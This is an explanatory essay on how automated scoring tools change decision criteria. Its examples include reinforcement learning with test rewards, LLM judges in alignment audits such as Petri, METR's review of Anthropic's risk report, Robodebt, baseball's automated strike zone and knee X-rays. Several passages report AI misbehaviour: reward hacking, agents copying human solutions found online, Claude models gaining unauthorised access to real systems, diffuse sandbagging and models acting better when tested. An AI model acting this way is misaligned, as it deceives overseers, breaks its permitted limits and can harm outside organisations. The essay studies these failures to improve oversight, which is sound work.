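AI companies also use tests to train models, in a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a task many times, and a program tests each attempt and rewards the ones that pass. Training then makes the model more likely to do what it did in the rewarded attempts.

In a common version, the training program compares each reward with the average for the same task. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a fix:

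| Attempt | Tests | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and tidy | Pass | 1 | +0.5 |
| Correct but messy | Pass | 1 | +0.5 |
| Correct and tidy, with a function name the tests don't expect | Fail | 0 | −0.5 |
| Incomplete and messy | Fail | 0 | −0.5 |

The two tidy attempts average zero, and so do the two messy ones, so training does not make the model more likely to write tidy code. It also makes the model less likely to write code like the third attempt, which a maintainer might have accepted. The fourth attempt would have received a full reward under a more lenient test.

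Using flawed tests to reward a model during training changes how it behaves in all its later work, while using them as a benchmark misleads the people who read the scores. Pupils similarly learn which phrases an essay-scoring program rewards, but training is meant to make the model adapt to its reward. METR warned that optimizing models for such measures could encourage reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the intended work, and might not make developers more productive. METR excluded several runs from its own study because the agent had found the human developer's solution online. An automated reward based only on the tests would have counted those runs as successes.

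Neither METR study shows that training with tests as rewards caused the quality problems. A model never trained on tests might also write messy code, and METR did not compare models trained with different rewards. Quality also improved from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet while tests were widely used as rewards, perhaps because companies reward other things as well. METR raises the possibility of using LLM judges to reward the qualities that tests miss, but this would work only as well as the judges assess those qualities.

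METR notes that maintainers' standards could also change as agents write and review more of the code, and that documentation and tidy formatting may matter less to an AI agent than to a person. If projects relaxed those requirements, acceptance rates would rise towards the test scores even if the patches were no better. A later study using the same method could then find a smaller gap, and researchers would need maintainers to re-review some of the 2026 patches to tell whether the models or the standards had changed.

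## AI models judging AI models in alignment work

Alignment research tries to get AI systems to behave as their developers intend, for example to be honest and avoid causing harm. Software tests are little help because no fixed check can settle whether an answer was misleading. AI companies therefore use LLM judges for much of the scoring. These are language models that score other models' output against a rubric. The scores influence how a company trains a model and whether it releases it, so a quality the judge doesn't score may have no effect on either.

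### From a goal to an average score

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for auditing the behaviour of language models, in October 2025. The company has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic's later account. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documents the current version, which Meridian develops with a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. An audit works like this:

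1. A researcher describes a situation to explore, in ordinary language. It might invite deception, or sycophancy, which means agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. Petri comes with more than 170 of these "seeds".
2. An auditor model plays the user, simulates any tools and holds a long conversation with the model under test.
3. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it on several kinds of misbehaviour, using the same rubric each time.
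4. Petri picks out the most worrying transcripts for people to read.
5. The company averages the scores and compares the model with others.

Part of the original goal can be lost at every step, starting with the rubric. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) used correctness and completeness to represent honesty. A model that gives a full and correct answer but lies about how it reached it could satisfy both. They also proposed tests of world knowledge as a more objective measure, because a model can't tell the truth without knowing it, but they accepted that honesty involves more than knowledge. A model that knew every answer would get full marks on these tests even if it deceived its users when it stood to gain.

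An AI judge that sees only a transcript may lack some of the facts that matter. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test and left it connected. A judge would have had to notice clues such as public internet addresses, and doubt the instructions, to tell a real attack from a practice one.

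People who know all the facts can still disagree about what such transcripts show. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later backed away from the letter (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

A judge that scores one conversation at a time will also miss conduct that shows only over a long period. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats "diffuse sandbagging" as a separate threat, in which a model deliberately underperforms by spreading small failures over a lot of work, so that each one looks like an ordinary mistake. A model may also behave better than usual if it recognises it is being tested. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tried to reduce this by making the simulated conversations more realistic.

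Averaging scores hides rare events. Notes titled *Petri* describe how Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on 362 scenarios, with two auditor models and three scorers from different companies, and averaged the scores over all conversations and scorers. If each auditor ran each scenario once, there were 724 conversations. On a scale from 1 (harmless) to 10 (alarming), one conversation that all three scorers rated 10 instead of 1 would raise the average by 9 ÷ 724, or about 0.01. Slight flattery in every conversation, scored 2 instead of 1, would raise it by 1. Step 4 partly makes up for this, because people should still get to read the one alarming transcript.

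### How much style counts

Early evidence on what LLM judges reward comes mostly from Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. For each question, the judge compares the tested model's answer with one from an older version of GPT-4 and scores how much better or worse it is. Developers used benchmarks like this to show that a new training method had made a model more helpful or less harmful.

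Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues asked the judge to rate each answer on five criteria as well as overall. They gave no order of priority and expected the criteria to count about equally. They measured how strongly models' scores on each criterion correlated with the models' overall scores. Averaged over four judges, the correlation was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

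These correlations don't establish that style determined the verdicts, because a judge that formed an overall impression first and then filled in a matching style score would produce the same 0.999. A second experiment comes closer to measuring how much weight the judge gave each criterion. The researchers took the best-performing model's answers, changed one feature at a time across all of them, and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again.

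| Change to every answer | Fall in the model's score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Obnoxious, sarcastic tone | 96% |

A model that wins half its comparisons would still win about 43 per cent of them if every answer contained an error, but only 2 per cent if every answer were sarcastic.

Sarcasm ran through the whole answer, while the error might be one sentence in a long one, so the two changes were not equally large. GPT-4o-mini was also a small, cheap model, and it may have been unable to identify the altered facts as wrong. Missing an error is a different fault from detecting it and giving it too little weight, much as misjudging a defendant's risk differs from giving that risk too little weight. A better-informed judge might correct the first fault but not the second. In either case, a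 developer training a model to raise this score would have gained more by improving its tone than its accuracy.

Some developers may have unintentionally trained their models to suit an AI judge's stylistic preferences. A small, fine-tuned version of Llama 3 ranked above GPT-4 on a benchmark scored by such a judge. Feuer and colleagues attributed the ranking to the model's "verbose, didactic, blandly polite" answers and called the result stylistic reward hacking.

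Human judges may have much the same taste. On the website Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two answers, and the resulting rankings had a correlation of 0.81 with those of Arena-Hard-Auto, which uses an LLM judge. But the human rankings correlated more strongly than the LLM judge's with HELM, a collection of tests with known right answers (0.68 against 0.40). The LLM judge seems to have exaggerated a preference that people already had, though the comparison covered only eight models and the difference could be chance.

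### Whether verdicts follow the rubric

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, returned to the same benchmark and the same five criteria with two new measures. The first, schematic adherence, is how much of a judge's overall verdict its own scores on the criteria can explain. They fitted this formula to each judge's verdicts:

verdict = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × safety + b₄ × conciseness + b₅ × style + remainder

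The b's are the judge's effective weights. If the judge always combined its five scores in the same way to reach a verdict, the remainder would be zero. The larger the remainder, the more the verdict depends on something other than those scores. The table uses a second version of the formula, which adds squares and products of the scores so that it can also capture rules such as "style counts only if the answer is correct".

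| Judge | Variation in verdicts left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

For the last of these judges, all five scores together were almost no help in predicting the verdict. Adding the squares and products raised the share explained by only 2 to 4 percentage points.

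Some of the unexplained remainder may come from the judge following its instructions, which asked it to consider how much each criterion mattered for the subject at hand. If it gave more weight to correctness in mathematics and to style in letter-writing, a single formula for all 500 questions would describe its judgments poorly. But GPT-4o-mini had the same instructions, and only 26 per cent was unexplained in its case, so the instructions are unlikely to account for most of DeepSeek's 90 per cent.

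The second measure, psychometric validity, comes from the methods psychologists use to check questionnaires. It combines two properties: whether a criterion's scores are consistent from question to question, and whether scores on different criteria measure different things. A school report would lack the second property if it graded effort, behaviour and attainment separately but each pupil always got the same grade for all three, because the three grades would give no more information than one.

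The correlations between most pairs of criteria in the rubric were above 0.93, so scores for correctness, completeness and style were nearly interchangeable. Conciseness was less closely correlated with the other criteria, but it had little effect on the verdict. Safety scored worse on validity, partly because judges often failed to give a usable safety score.

A good judge would produce some correlation too, since models that give more correct answers may also write better ones. Arena-Hard-Auto has no equivalent of the trick essays that ETS commissioned to test its scoring program. The 0.93 figure therefore shows that the benchmark can't separate the criteria, but it doesn't show whether the judge could separate them on better-chosen answers.

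Readers of the published ranking would not have noticed any of this. Arena-Hard-Auto converts the verdicts into ratings by a method similar to the Elo system in chess, after which the five criteria explain 99.8 per cent of the variation. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues regard that as an illusion of stability. That is a little harsh, because combining hundreds of verdicts does cancel out random errors. But it preserves any preference that the judge applies consistently, such as favouring a certain style, and a ranking looks equally stable whichever quality the judge favoured.

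### The same review in different words

A newer experiment on AI judges of peer reviews kept the reviews' content fixed and changed only the wording. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (Amirshahi, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 LLM-based metrics meant to measure the content of a scientific review, such as how thorough, fair or constructive it is. The experiment used 674 human reviews of papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS between 2021 and 2024, along with 4,044 LLM rewrites that kept every judgment, argument and recommendation. GPT-5-mini scored both the originals and the rewrites.

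Three graduate students checked whether the rewrites were faithful by comparing 50 of them with the originals, and two students read each pair. In 94 per cent of their answers, they said the two versions would give the paper's author equivalent feedback.

The rewrites nonetheless got significantly different scores on 23 of the 29 metrics. The other six passed a stricter test of robustness, which required positive evidence that a metric's average change was less than a fifth of the standard deviation of the changes. The table gives a selection.

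| Metric | Scale | Average change after rewriting | Change as a share of the scale | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical depth (ScholarPeer) | 1–10 | −1.19 | −13% | No |
| Comprehensiveness (RottenReviews) | 0–5 | +0.38 | +8% | No |
| Overall depth (ReviewEval) | 0–1 | +0.06 | +6% | No |
| Overall score (RottenReviews) | 0–100 | +5.57 | +6% | No |
| Criticism (REMOR) | 0–1 | +0.02 | +2% | Yes |
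| Relevance (RottenReviews) | 0–5 | +0.01 | +0.2% | No |

The 23 failures varied somewhat in size. The relevance metric moved by only 0.2 per cent of its scale but still failed because its scores hardly varied. At least 13 of the 23 metrics moved by more than 5 per cent of their scale, which is enough to matter when comparing human reviewers with AI ones.

Scores mostly rose on three of the four sets of metrics and fell on the fourth, ScholarPeer, which rates each review against a human-written one. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that rewriting made the reviews less like the human-written ones. Because the direction varies, subtracting a fixed amount can't correct for polish. Changing the judge wouldn't help much either, as Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same classification for 24 of the 29 metrics.

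A clearer review may be more constructive, so a small rise on that metric could be fair. The drop of 0.42 on a ten-point scale for technical accuracy is harder to defend, because the technical content was the same. LLMs also wrote all the rewrites, and models tend to favour LLM-written text, as the experiments on résumé screening showed. The rise on the other three sets could therefore come partly from that preference rather than from better organisation, neither of which was in the rubric.

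The six robust metrics mostly measure concrete things, such as how many insights a review contains or how much it discusses the methods. Scores on broad metrics, such as fairness and depth, changed more. Rewording therefore seems to affect a rubric less when it is based on specific points, though such a rubric risks leaving out whatever doesn't break down into points.

### Noise, leniency and the choice of judge

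Several studies from 2026 examine how far a score depends on the judge. Some of the variation is random. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that when the same judge repeated the same comparison, its verdict changed 13.6 per cent of the time on average. Repeating each judgment and taking the majority is a simple way to reduce this error, though it requires more runs. For the least stable questions, which made up 28 per cent of the dataset, the paper recommends 15 or more repeats.

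A judge can also give stable verdicts that are wrong. *Reliability without Validity* covers 21 judges from nine providers and about 541,000 judgments. Many studies report how often a judge agrees with a reference answer, but a judge that guesses between two options will be right half the time. A measure called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

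If a judge agrees with people on 65 per cent of two-way choices, its kappa is (0.65 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.30. Across the audit, kappa was 33 to 41 points lower than raw agreement. Some judges gave highly repeatable verdicts that depended heavily on which answer came first.

Judges differ in strictness too. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten reasoning models in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026). They found that design choices rarely affected how accurately the judges classified answers as right or wrong, and they consider LLM judges broadly trustworthy in aggregate. But more detailed instructions cut leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and replacing the model changed it by up to 56.1 points.

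Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. Judge A passes 40 of the right answers and none of the wrong ones. Judge B passes all 50 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Each judge makes 10 mistakes, so both are 90 per cent accurate, but the model scores 40 with A and 60 with B. If a company switched from A to B between two releases, the model's score would rise by 20 points even if the model had not changed.

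The main change in this example is a threshold shift. A new judge can also weigh the criteria differently, in which case replacing the old judge is criterion drift under an unchanged rubric. A reader who sees only the two scores can't tell whether the model changed or the judge did, which Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) treat as a problem of validity in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*.

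Many reported improvements may be too small for benchmarks scored by AI judges to detect reliably. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimates that the smallest difference such a benchmark can reliably detect is between 0.41 and 1.24 points on a scale of 0 to 5, depending on the benchmark. The median improvement in the published work it examined was 0.28 points.

### The case for LLM judges

People could not read most of what AI companies now need to check. After discovering the break-ins during its security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. A person reading one flagged transcript a minute, 2,000 hours a year, would need about 77 years to finish. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

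Even a large AI-run search can be incomplete. An earlier one covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a whole set from runs with internet access, including the fourth incident. Anthropic found that set while preparing transcripts for METR.

LLM judges are also fairly consistent. In a matched comparison, *Ask Which, Not How Good* found that they agreed with themselves more than human experts did, and far more than crowd workers did. The paper attributes the limits of judged benchmarks to scoring answers one at a time against a rubric, not to using LLMs. Human graders working that way would face similar limits and cost more.

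A consistent judge is less useful if it consistently favors the wrong thing. *ValueBlindBench* (2026), which is about judging investment arguments, warns that an untested LLM judge replaces "a known noise source with an unknown bias". Adding human graders helps because their individual quirks partly cancel out, but copies of one model share the same quirks, and related models share many of them. *Ask Which, Not How Good* found 2.17 times as much disagreement between judges from different model families as between judges from the same family. Using scorers from three companies for Mythos Preview was therefore a sensible precaution, though it doesn't correct for biases that all three share.

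Anyone can also read an LLM judge's rubric and, more usefully, rerun the judge. The experiments with sarcasm and rewritten reviews were possible only because an LLM judge can score thousands of altered texts, whereas human raters would tire, remember the originals or guess the purpose. The rubric's wording does not reveal how much each feature of a text affects the score, but researchers can measure this before a company relies on the judge. In that respect, an LLM judge is easier to hold accountable than a panel that deliberates in private.

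### Checking Petri's judge against people

Petri's human check is to have people read the transcripts the judge model rates most worrying, which will expose false alarms. If the judge flags 20 of 724 conversations and the readers agree on 18, its flags are usually right.

But suppose the judge also failed to flag 12 conversations in which the model deceived the user. Nobody reads unflagged conversations, so agreement on the flagged ones stays at 90 per cent however many the judge misses. To estimate the misses, people would have to make reference judgments by reading some of the 704 unflagged conversations without seeing the scores. They would have to read a lot of them, because a random sample of 50 would have about a 40 per cent chance of including none of the 12.

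A person who sees the judge's explanation first may also tend to accept it. Someone who opens a transcript because Petri rated it alarming already knows the judge's verdict, whereas the caseworkers in Colorado formed their own view before looking up a child's risk score.

Companies combine audits like this with other methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists three approaches: fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to bring out bad behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that each has limits. Monitoring covers real work instead of simulated conversations, but the volume means a model usually has to do the first reading there too.

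### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report in which it argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that conflict with what their developers intended. One step in the argument is that the models very probably have no severe misalignment that shows up in most situations and that Anthropic has failed to notice. Anthropic gave four reasons: its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way it had trained these particular models, and the results of its alignment assessment. Only the assessment results rest directly on audits of the finished models. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the whole risk assessment.

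Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

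This objection holds even if every score is correct. A low average score for deception is evidence about how a model behaved in the audited conversations, as far as the judge could tell. Anthropic needed evidence about what the model would do elsewhere, including when it had a reason to hide its aims. How long the conclusion will hold also depends on why the models are safe. If they are safe because they are well aligned, more capable successors trained in the same way might be safe too. But if they just lack the ability to do great harm, each gain in capability weakens the argument, even while the alignment scores stay the same.

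Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could assess the reasoning but could not rescore the transcripts. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, but it made no redactions and they did not change their conclusions. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

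METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the risk from AI systems that speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold by then.

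## What the cases share and where they differ

In most of the eight cases, a tool made one part of a judgment easy to record and left another part out or made it less prominent. The cases differ in how the criteria changed, how much harm followed and how clearly the tool was responsible. The last column of the table rates only the evidence that the tool caused a change in criteria.

| Case | Stated criterion | What the tool represented | Route of change | Who noticed, and how | Time taken | Evidence that the tool was the cause |
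|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Income in each fortnight | Yearly income, averaged | Proxy | Recipients and welfare groups, from plainly wrong debts | Months to notice, three years to stop | Strong for the loss of timing, weak for the false debts as a whole |
| Essay scoring | Quality of writing and argument | Length, errors, structure, vocabulary | Proxy, then adaptation by writers | Developers and critics, from trick essays and country comparisons | Known before its use on the GRE | Strong for machine marks, weak for reported GRE scores |
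| Risk scores | Risk, weighed against liberty, blame or harm to a family | Risk alone | Prominence | Researchers, from experiments and court records | 17 years in Virginia | Moderate for some sentences, though better information could explain them |
| AI interviewers | Interview and test results | An interview the recruiter did not conduct | Probably prominence | Researchers, from a randomised experiment | About five months | Moderate, since a colleague's interview might have had the same effect |
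| Humanities grants | Scholarly merit, then links to DEI | Short project descriptions | Omission, and a loosely worded question | Grantees who sued, from documents a court ordered | Over eight months | Weak for most cancellations, moderate for the oddest flags |
| Peer review | Soundness, clarity, significance, originality | Mostly the text of the paper | Omission or prominence | Researchers, from labelled reviews | Two to three years after ChatGPT's release | Weak, with no change in acceptances shown |
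| Software tests | Quality of a code change | Whether the tests pass | Proxy | METR, by asking maintainers | 19 months | Strong, since both judged the same patches |
| LLM judges | Honesty, correctness, safety | An answer or transcript, scored by rubric | Proxy | Researchers, by altering answers | No clear starting date | Strong for scores, weak for training and release decisions |

### Replaced and reweighted criteria

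Robodebt and the software tests replaced a criterion outright. Robodebt's averaged calculation left out when a person earned their income, and test scores don't measure whether code is tidy. A single case, such as a payslip showing no income in March or a patch that passes the tests without fixing the bug, can be enough to expose the replacement. This is probably why welfare recipients who knew nothing about the program could spot the fault within months.

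A change in a criterion's weight is much harder to notice. The interview still counted in the Philippine hiring experiment, and no rejected applicant could have worked out from their own case that it counted for less. Researchers needed a regression on data from thousands of applicants to find the change. Similarly, an author whose original paper was rejected because reviewers had begun to care slightly more about soundness would not be able to tell this from the rejection alone.

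The table probably underrepresents reweighting, because people complain about replaced criteria, but researchers tend to discover reweighted ones only if an institution gives them its records or lets them run an experiment.

The humanities grants don't fit either description well. Officials chose the new criterion themselves, and ChatGPT then applied it so broadly that it covered things like air conditioning.

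### Tools that decide and tools that advise

A tool can change the criteria without making the decision. The AI interviewer only asked questions, and recruiters still gave the interview less weight. Two other cases fit the expectation that a tool is more likely to change the criteria if it makes the decision than if it only advises. Under Robodebt, the averaged income counted unless the recipient disproved it, while Colorado caseworkers rarely changed course because of their risk score.

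A better guide may be whether the person deciding had formed a view before seeing the tool's output and knew something the tool left out. Both were true of the caseworkers. Recruiters lost some of their direct knowledge when they stopped conducting the interviews, and a judge with five minutes for a bail hearing may start from the score. These few cases differ in many other ways, so this pattern is more of a hypothesis than a result.

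### Where harm is documented

The harm is best documented in the two cases where people's intentions explain most of what happened. The Australian government was under pressure to find savings and took about A$751 million from people with no legal basis for doing so. DOGE cancelled more than 1,400 grants, including most of those that ChatGPT had not flagged.

Researchers found little harm in the cases where they could assign a tool at random. The Philippine company had more new staff still in their jobs after a month, and average review scores at ICML hardly moved. But no government would let researchers assign unlawful debts at random, and institutions that agree to an experiment may be more careful than most. These results are therefore weak evidence of how harmful criterion drift usually is.

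For peer review and LLM judges, the harm is only suspected so far. Researchers have found differences in comments and scores, but they haven't traced a wrongly rejected paper or an unsafe model release to a change in the weight given to a criterion.

### Baseball's announced strike zone

Major League Baseball (MLB) published a new criterion that a machine could measure when it introduced its tool. If a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an area over home plate. Otherwise, the umpire calls it a ball. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let the batter walk to first base.

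Since the 2026 season, the batter, catcher and pitcher have been able to challenge a ball or strike call, which the Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) system settles using 12 cameras. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails.

Baseball already had several strike zones, as the MLB Players Association's *ABS Challenge Strike Zone Comparison* explains.

| Zone | Top | Bottom | Shape |
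|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook | Midpoint between the shoulders and the top of the trousers | Just below the kneecap | Three-dimensional, over the whole plate |
| Used to grade umpires | 1.5 ball widths above the belt buckle, with a 1-inch buffer | Hollow beneath the back kneecap, with a 1-inch buffer | Three-dimensional |
| Called by umpires | Varies with the count | Varies with the count | Roughly oval |
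| ABS | 53.5 per cent of the batter's height | 27 per cent of the batter's height | Flat rectangle, 17 inches wide, at the middle of the plate |

For a six-foot batter, the ABS rectangle runs from 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground and covers about 324 square inches. A pitch is a strike if any part of the ball touches the rectangle. Since a baseball is about 2.9 inches across, its centre can pass anywhere within an area of about 436 square inches for the pitch to be a strike.

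FanGraphs' *The Strike Zone Is Shrinking. Here's How* (2026) measured the zone from actual calls, drawing its edge where a strike and a ball were equally likely. It compared pitches up to 25 April in 2025 and 2026. For a six-foot batter, the called zone shrank from about 454 square inches to 439 (the 95 per cent confidence interval for the decrease was 8 to 22). The top dropped by about an inch and the bottom by half an inch. The bottom would have risen if umpires had simply copied the ABS zone, since the players' association had calculated that the bottom of that zone was about an inch higher than the bottom of the called zone.

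Players made 10,557 challenges over the season, or 4.35 a game, and 54 per cent succeeded, according to the Associated Press's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). But these reversals explain almost none of the strike zone's shrinkage. When FanGraphs restored the umpires' original calls, the zone was still nearly as small, because umpires had changed how they called pitches that nobody challenged.

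Umpires had good reason to adjust their calls to the automated ball-strike (ABS) zone, because the stadium's video board shows everyone when the system overrules them. UmpScorecards' *Automated Balls and Strikes* (2026) adopts the ABS zone for the website's umpire ratings and calls it "a formal redefinition of what a strike is". The system can therefore influence calls beyond the four or so it settles each game. It may not be the only cause of the change, though, since FanGraphs notes that changes in how the league evaluates umpires have moved the called zone before.

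Umpires had also been giving weight to things that the rulebook doesn't mention. They called a smaller strike zone when the batter had two strikes and a larger one when the pitcher was behind in the count. In early 2026, the zone with no strikes was 8 per cent smaller than a year earlier, but the zone with two strikes was only 1 per cent smaller, so the difference between them was shrinking. FanGraphs is confident of the effect but not of its size. Catchers also influence umpires by "framing", or catching a pitch so that it looks like a strike. TSN (2026) reported early in the season that framing by the top 30 catchers was worth nearly 20 per cent fewer runs than the year before.

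ABS brought calls closer to the written rule by reducing the influence of the count and the catcher's glove, but it also moved them further away because it does not account for the batter's stance. Defector's *What Is a Strike* (2026) points out that the 2026 rulebook still defines the zone by the batter's body and stance. ABS uses only the batter's height, so a batter who crouches gets a lower zone under the rulebook but the same zone under ABS.

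The league was open about this. It had tested automated calls in lower leagues since 2019, and Newsday reports that it raised the top of the strike zone from 51 to 53.5 per cent of the batter's height in 2024 after pitchers complained. A committee that included players and an umpire then approved the challenge system, according to *Looking ahead to MLB's new Ball-Strike Challenge System* (2026). In Australia, by contrast, the proposal to Cabinet stated that the method of assessing income would not change.

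Openness would have fixed only part of Robodebt. If the Australian Parliament had openly adopted a yearly income test, the debts might have been lawful, but a person with no pay in March would still have had less help that month. The strike zone is different because it is a convention, so players can agree to put its top at 53.5 per cent of a batter's height without getting any fact wrong.

### Knee pain that the standard grade missed

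A machine can also widen the range of things people judge. Radiologists usually rate knee arthritis by the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which is based on the damage visible on an X-ray. Doctors developed the scale decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Earlier researchers had attributed the extra pain to causes outside the knee, such as stress.

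In 2021 five researchers at Stanford, Harvard, Chicago and Berkeley tested the other possibility, that the grade was missing something inside the knee:

1. They took 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 patients and trained a neural network to predict the pain that each patient had reported in that knee. The network did not learn from the radiologists' grades.
2. They ran it on 11,320 X-rays from 1,295 other patients.
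3. They compared the pain of Black patients with that of other patients, first without any adjustment, then among knees with similar grades, and then among knees with similar predictions from the network.

| Adjustment | Gap in pain score | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | – |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Network's prediction | 6.1 points | 43% |

The network predicted pain better than the grade did even within racial groups, so recognising a patient's race from the X-ray cannot fully explain its advantage. The diversity of the training data also mattered. When trained without any Black patients, the network explained 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times when trained on equally large sets that included them.

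This result was possible because the network was trained to predict the patients' own reports, which gave the researchers a way to check the standard grade independently of the radiologists' judgment. A network trained to reproduce the radiologists' grades would have learned to ignore whatever they ignored, just as an essay-scoring program fitted to human marks learns the raters' habits.

Using the network's measure could change treatment substantially. In a simulation that kept the total number of severe knees the same, it doubled the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement surgery, from 11 to 22 per cent. But no surgeon used the network in the study, and it explained only 16 per cent of the variation in pain, compared with 10 per cent for the grade. The researchers could not tell which features of the X-rays the network relied on.

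A pattern that predicts pain also may not be damage that surgery can repair. If a hospital adopted the network's measure, "severe" would no longer mean what radiologists now mean by it. That could well be an improvement, but the hospital would need to say that the meaning had changed and check whether the additional patients benefited from surgery.

### The argument from human inconsistency

A stronger defence of machine-friendly criteria is that people apply the richer ones badly. Psychologists have compared human experts with formulas for about a century. Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the best-known work on the subject, argued that a formula would do at least as well as a clinician given the same data. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in their review *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found that formulas were on average about 10 per cent more accurate.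 Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that formulas were ahead by about five percentage points or more in 46 per cent of that review's 136 comparisons, roughly level in 48 per cent and clearly behind in less than 6 per cent.

The formulas can be simple. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave Illinois prisoners one point for each of 21 favourable facts, such as having held a job. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime after release, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

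Recht argues that formulas win almost by definition once everyone agrees to score predictions by their average accuracy. Suppose a parole board has a group of prisoners with identical records, and a share q of them will reoffend. Someone predicts a probability p for each, and the penalty is the squared distance between the prediction and what happens (1 for reoffending, 0 for not). The average penalty is:

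q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Only the last term depends on the prediction, and it is zero when p equals q, so the best prediction for everyone in the group is the group's rate. If 30 per cent reoffend, predicting 0.3 for each person gives a penalty of 0.21. If an officer instead predicts 0.1 for half of them and 0.5 for the other half, on a hunch unrelated to the outcome, the inconsistency adds 0.04 and raises the penalty to 0.25.

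But if the officer has noticed a real difference, and the two halves reoffend at 10 and 50 per cent, the penalty falls to 0.17. Meehl's own example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays but has just broken a leg. Meehl accepted that a person might notice such exceptions, but wanted to check how often people were right when they claimed to have found one.

This is good evidence for using formulas to predict a known outcome, but it doesn't establish which outcome to predict or how much a prediction should count. A bail formula may predict rearrest better than a judge does, but no later event shows whether the judge gave the defendant's liberty its proper weight. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) raises a similar problem in medicine, where the studies compared assessments of risk and so couldn't show that doctors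 would make better decisions by following guidelines.

*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* cites newer work in which simple rules of thumb sometimes beat statistical models. Formulas also go out of date as the population changes, and Recht notes that some medical risk scores stay in use for decades after they stop working well.

The research supports combining information consistently, which doesn't require criteria that a machine can measure. Meehl allowed the data to include interviews and a clinician's observations. People seem fairly good at gathering information but worse at combining it. A funder worried about erratic panels could therefore ask experts to score originality and then combine their scores with fixed weights, without needing a program that measures originality by unusual wording.

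Robodebt was consistent in this sense, but it could assign the same debt to someone who owed nothing and someone the department had overpaid. Human inconsistency is a good reason to use a formula only if the formula's inputs differ between such people.

### Free text and the limits of the written record

Many of the older tools left information out because it didn't fit a form. LLMs can read ordinary prose, so this problem should shrink. Recht observes that the range of machine-readable data keeps growing, citing LLMs processing electronic health records. An LLM could also read the new reports of abuse or neglect that the Colorado risk score leaves out.

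The model can then use information that does not fit a form, but only if somebody has written it down and provided it. This last step is easy to overlook. Fox gave ChatGPT only short descriptions of the humanities grants, so its ability to read long documents made no difference.

Other knowledge is never written down. A caseworker may remember a family from an earlier visit, and a maintainer may know why a project abandoned an approach years ago. Institutions can record more, as the Philippine company did with its interviews, but a transcript doesn't include everything a recruiter learns from meeting an applicant.

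Relying more on written records would also favour people who write well or can get help with writing. Everyone at least answers the same questions on a form, but a person writing free text may lose out by failing to mention a fact that nobody asked about.

Even when a fact is included, it may have almost no effect on an LLM's decision. The LLM judge that penalised sarcasm far more than a factual error had received the whole answer. An auditor can see that a form lacks a field, but can't tell from an LLM's input whether a crucial sentence in it affected the decision.

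## How to detect a change in criteria

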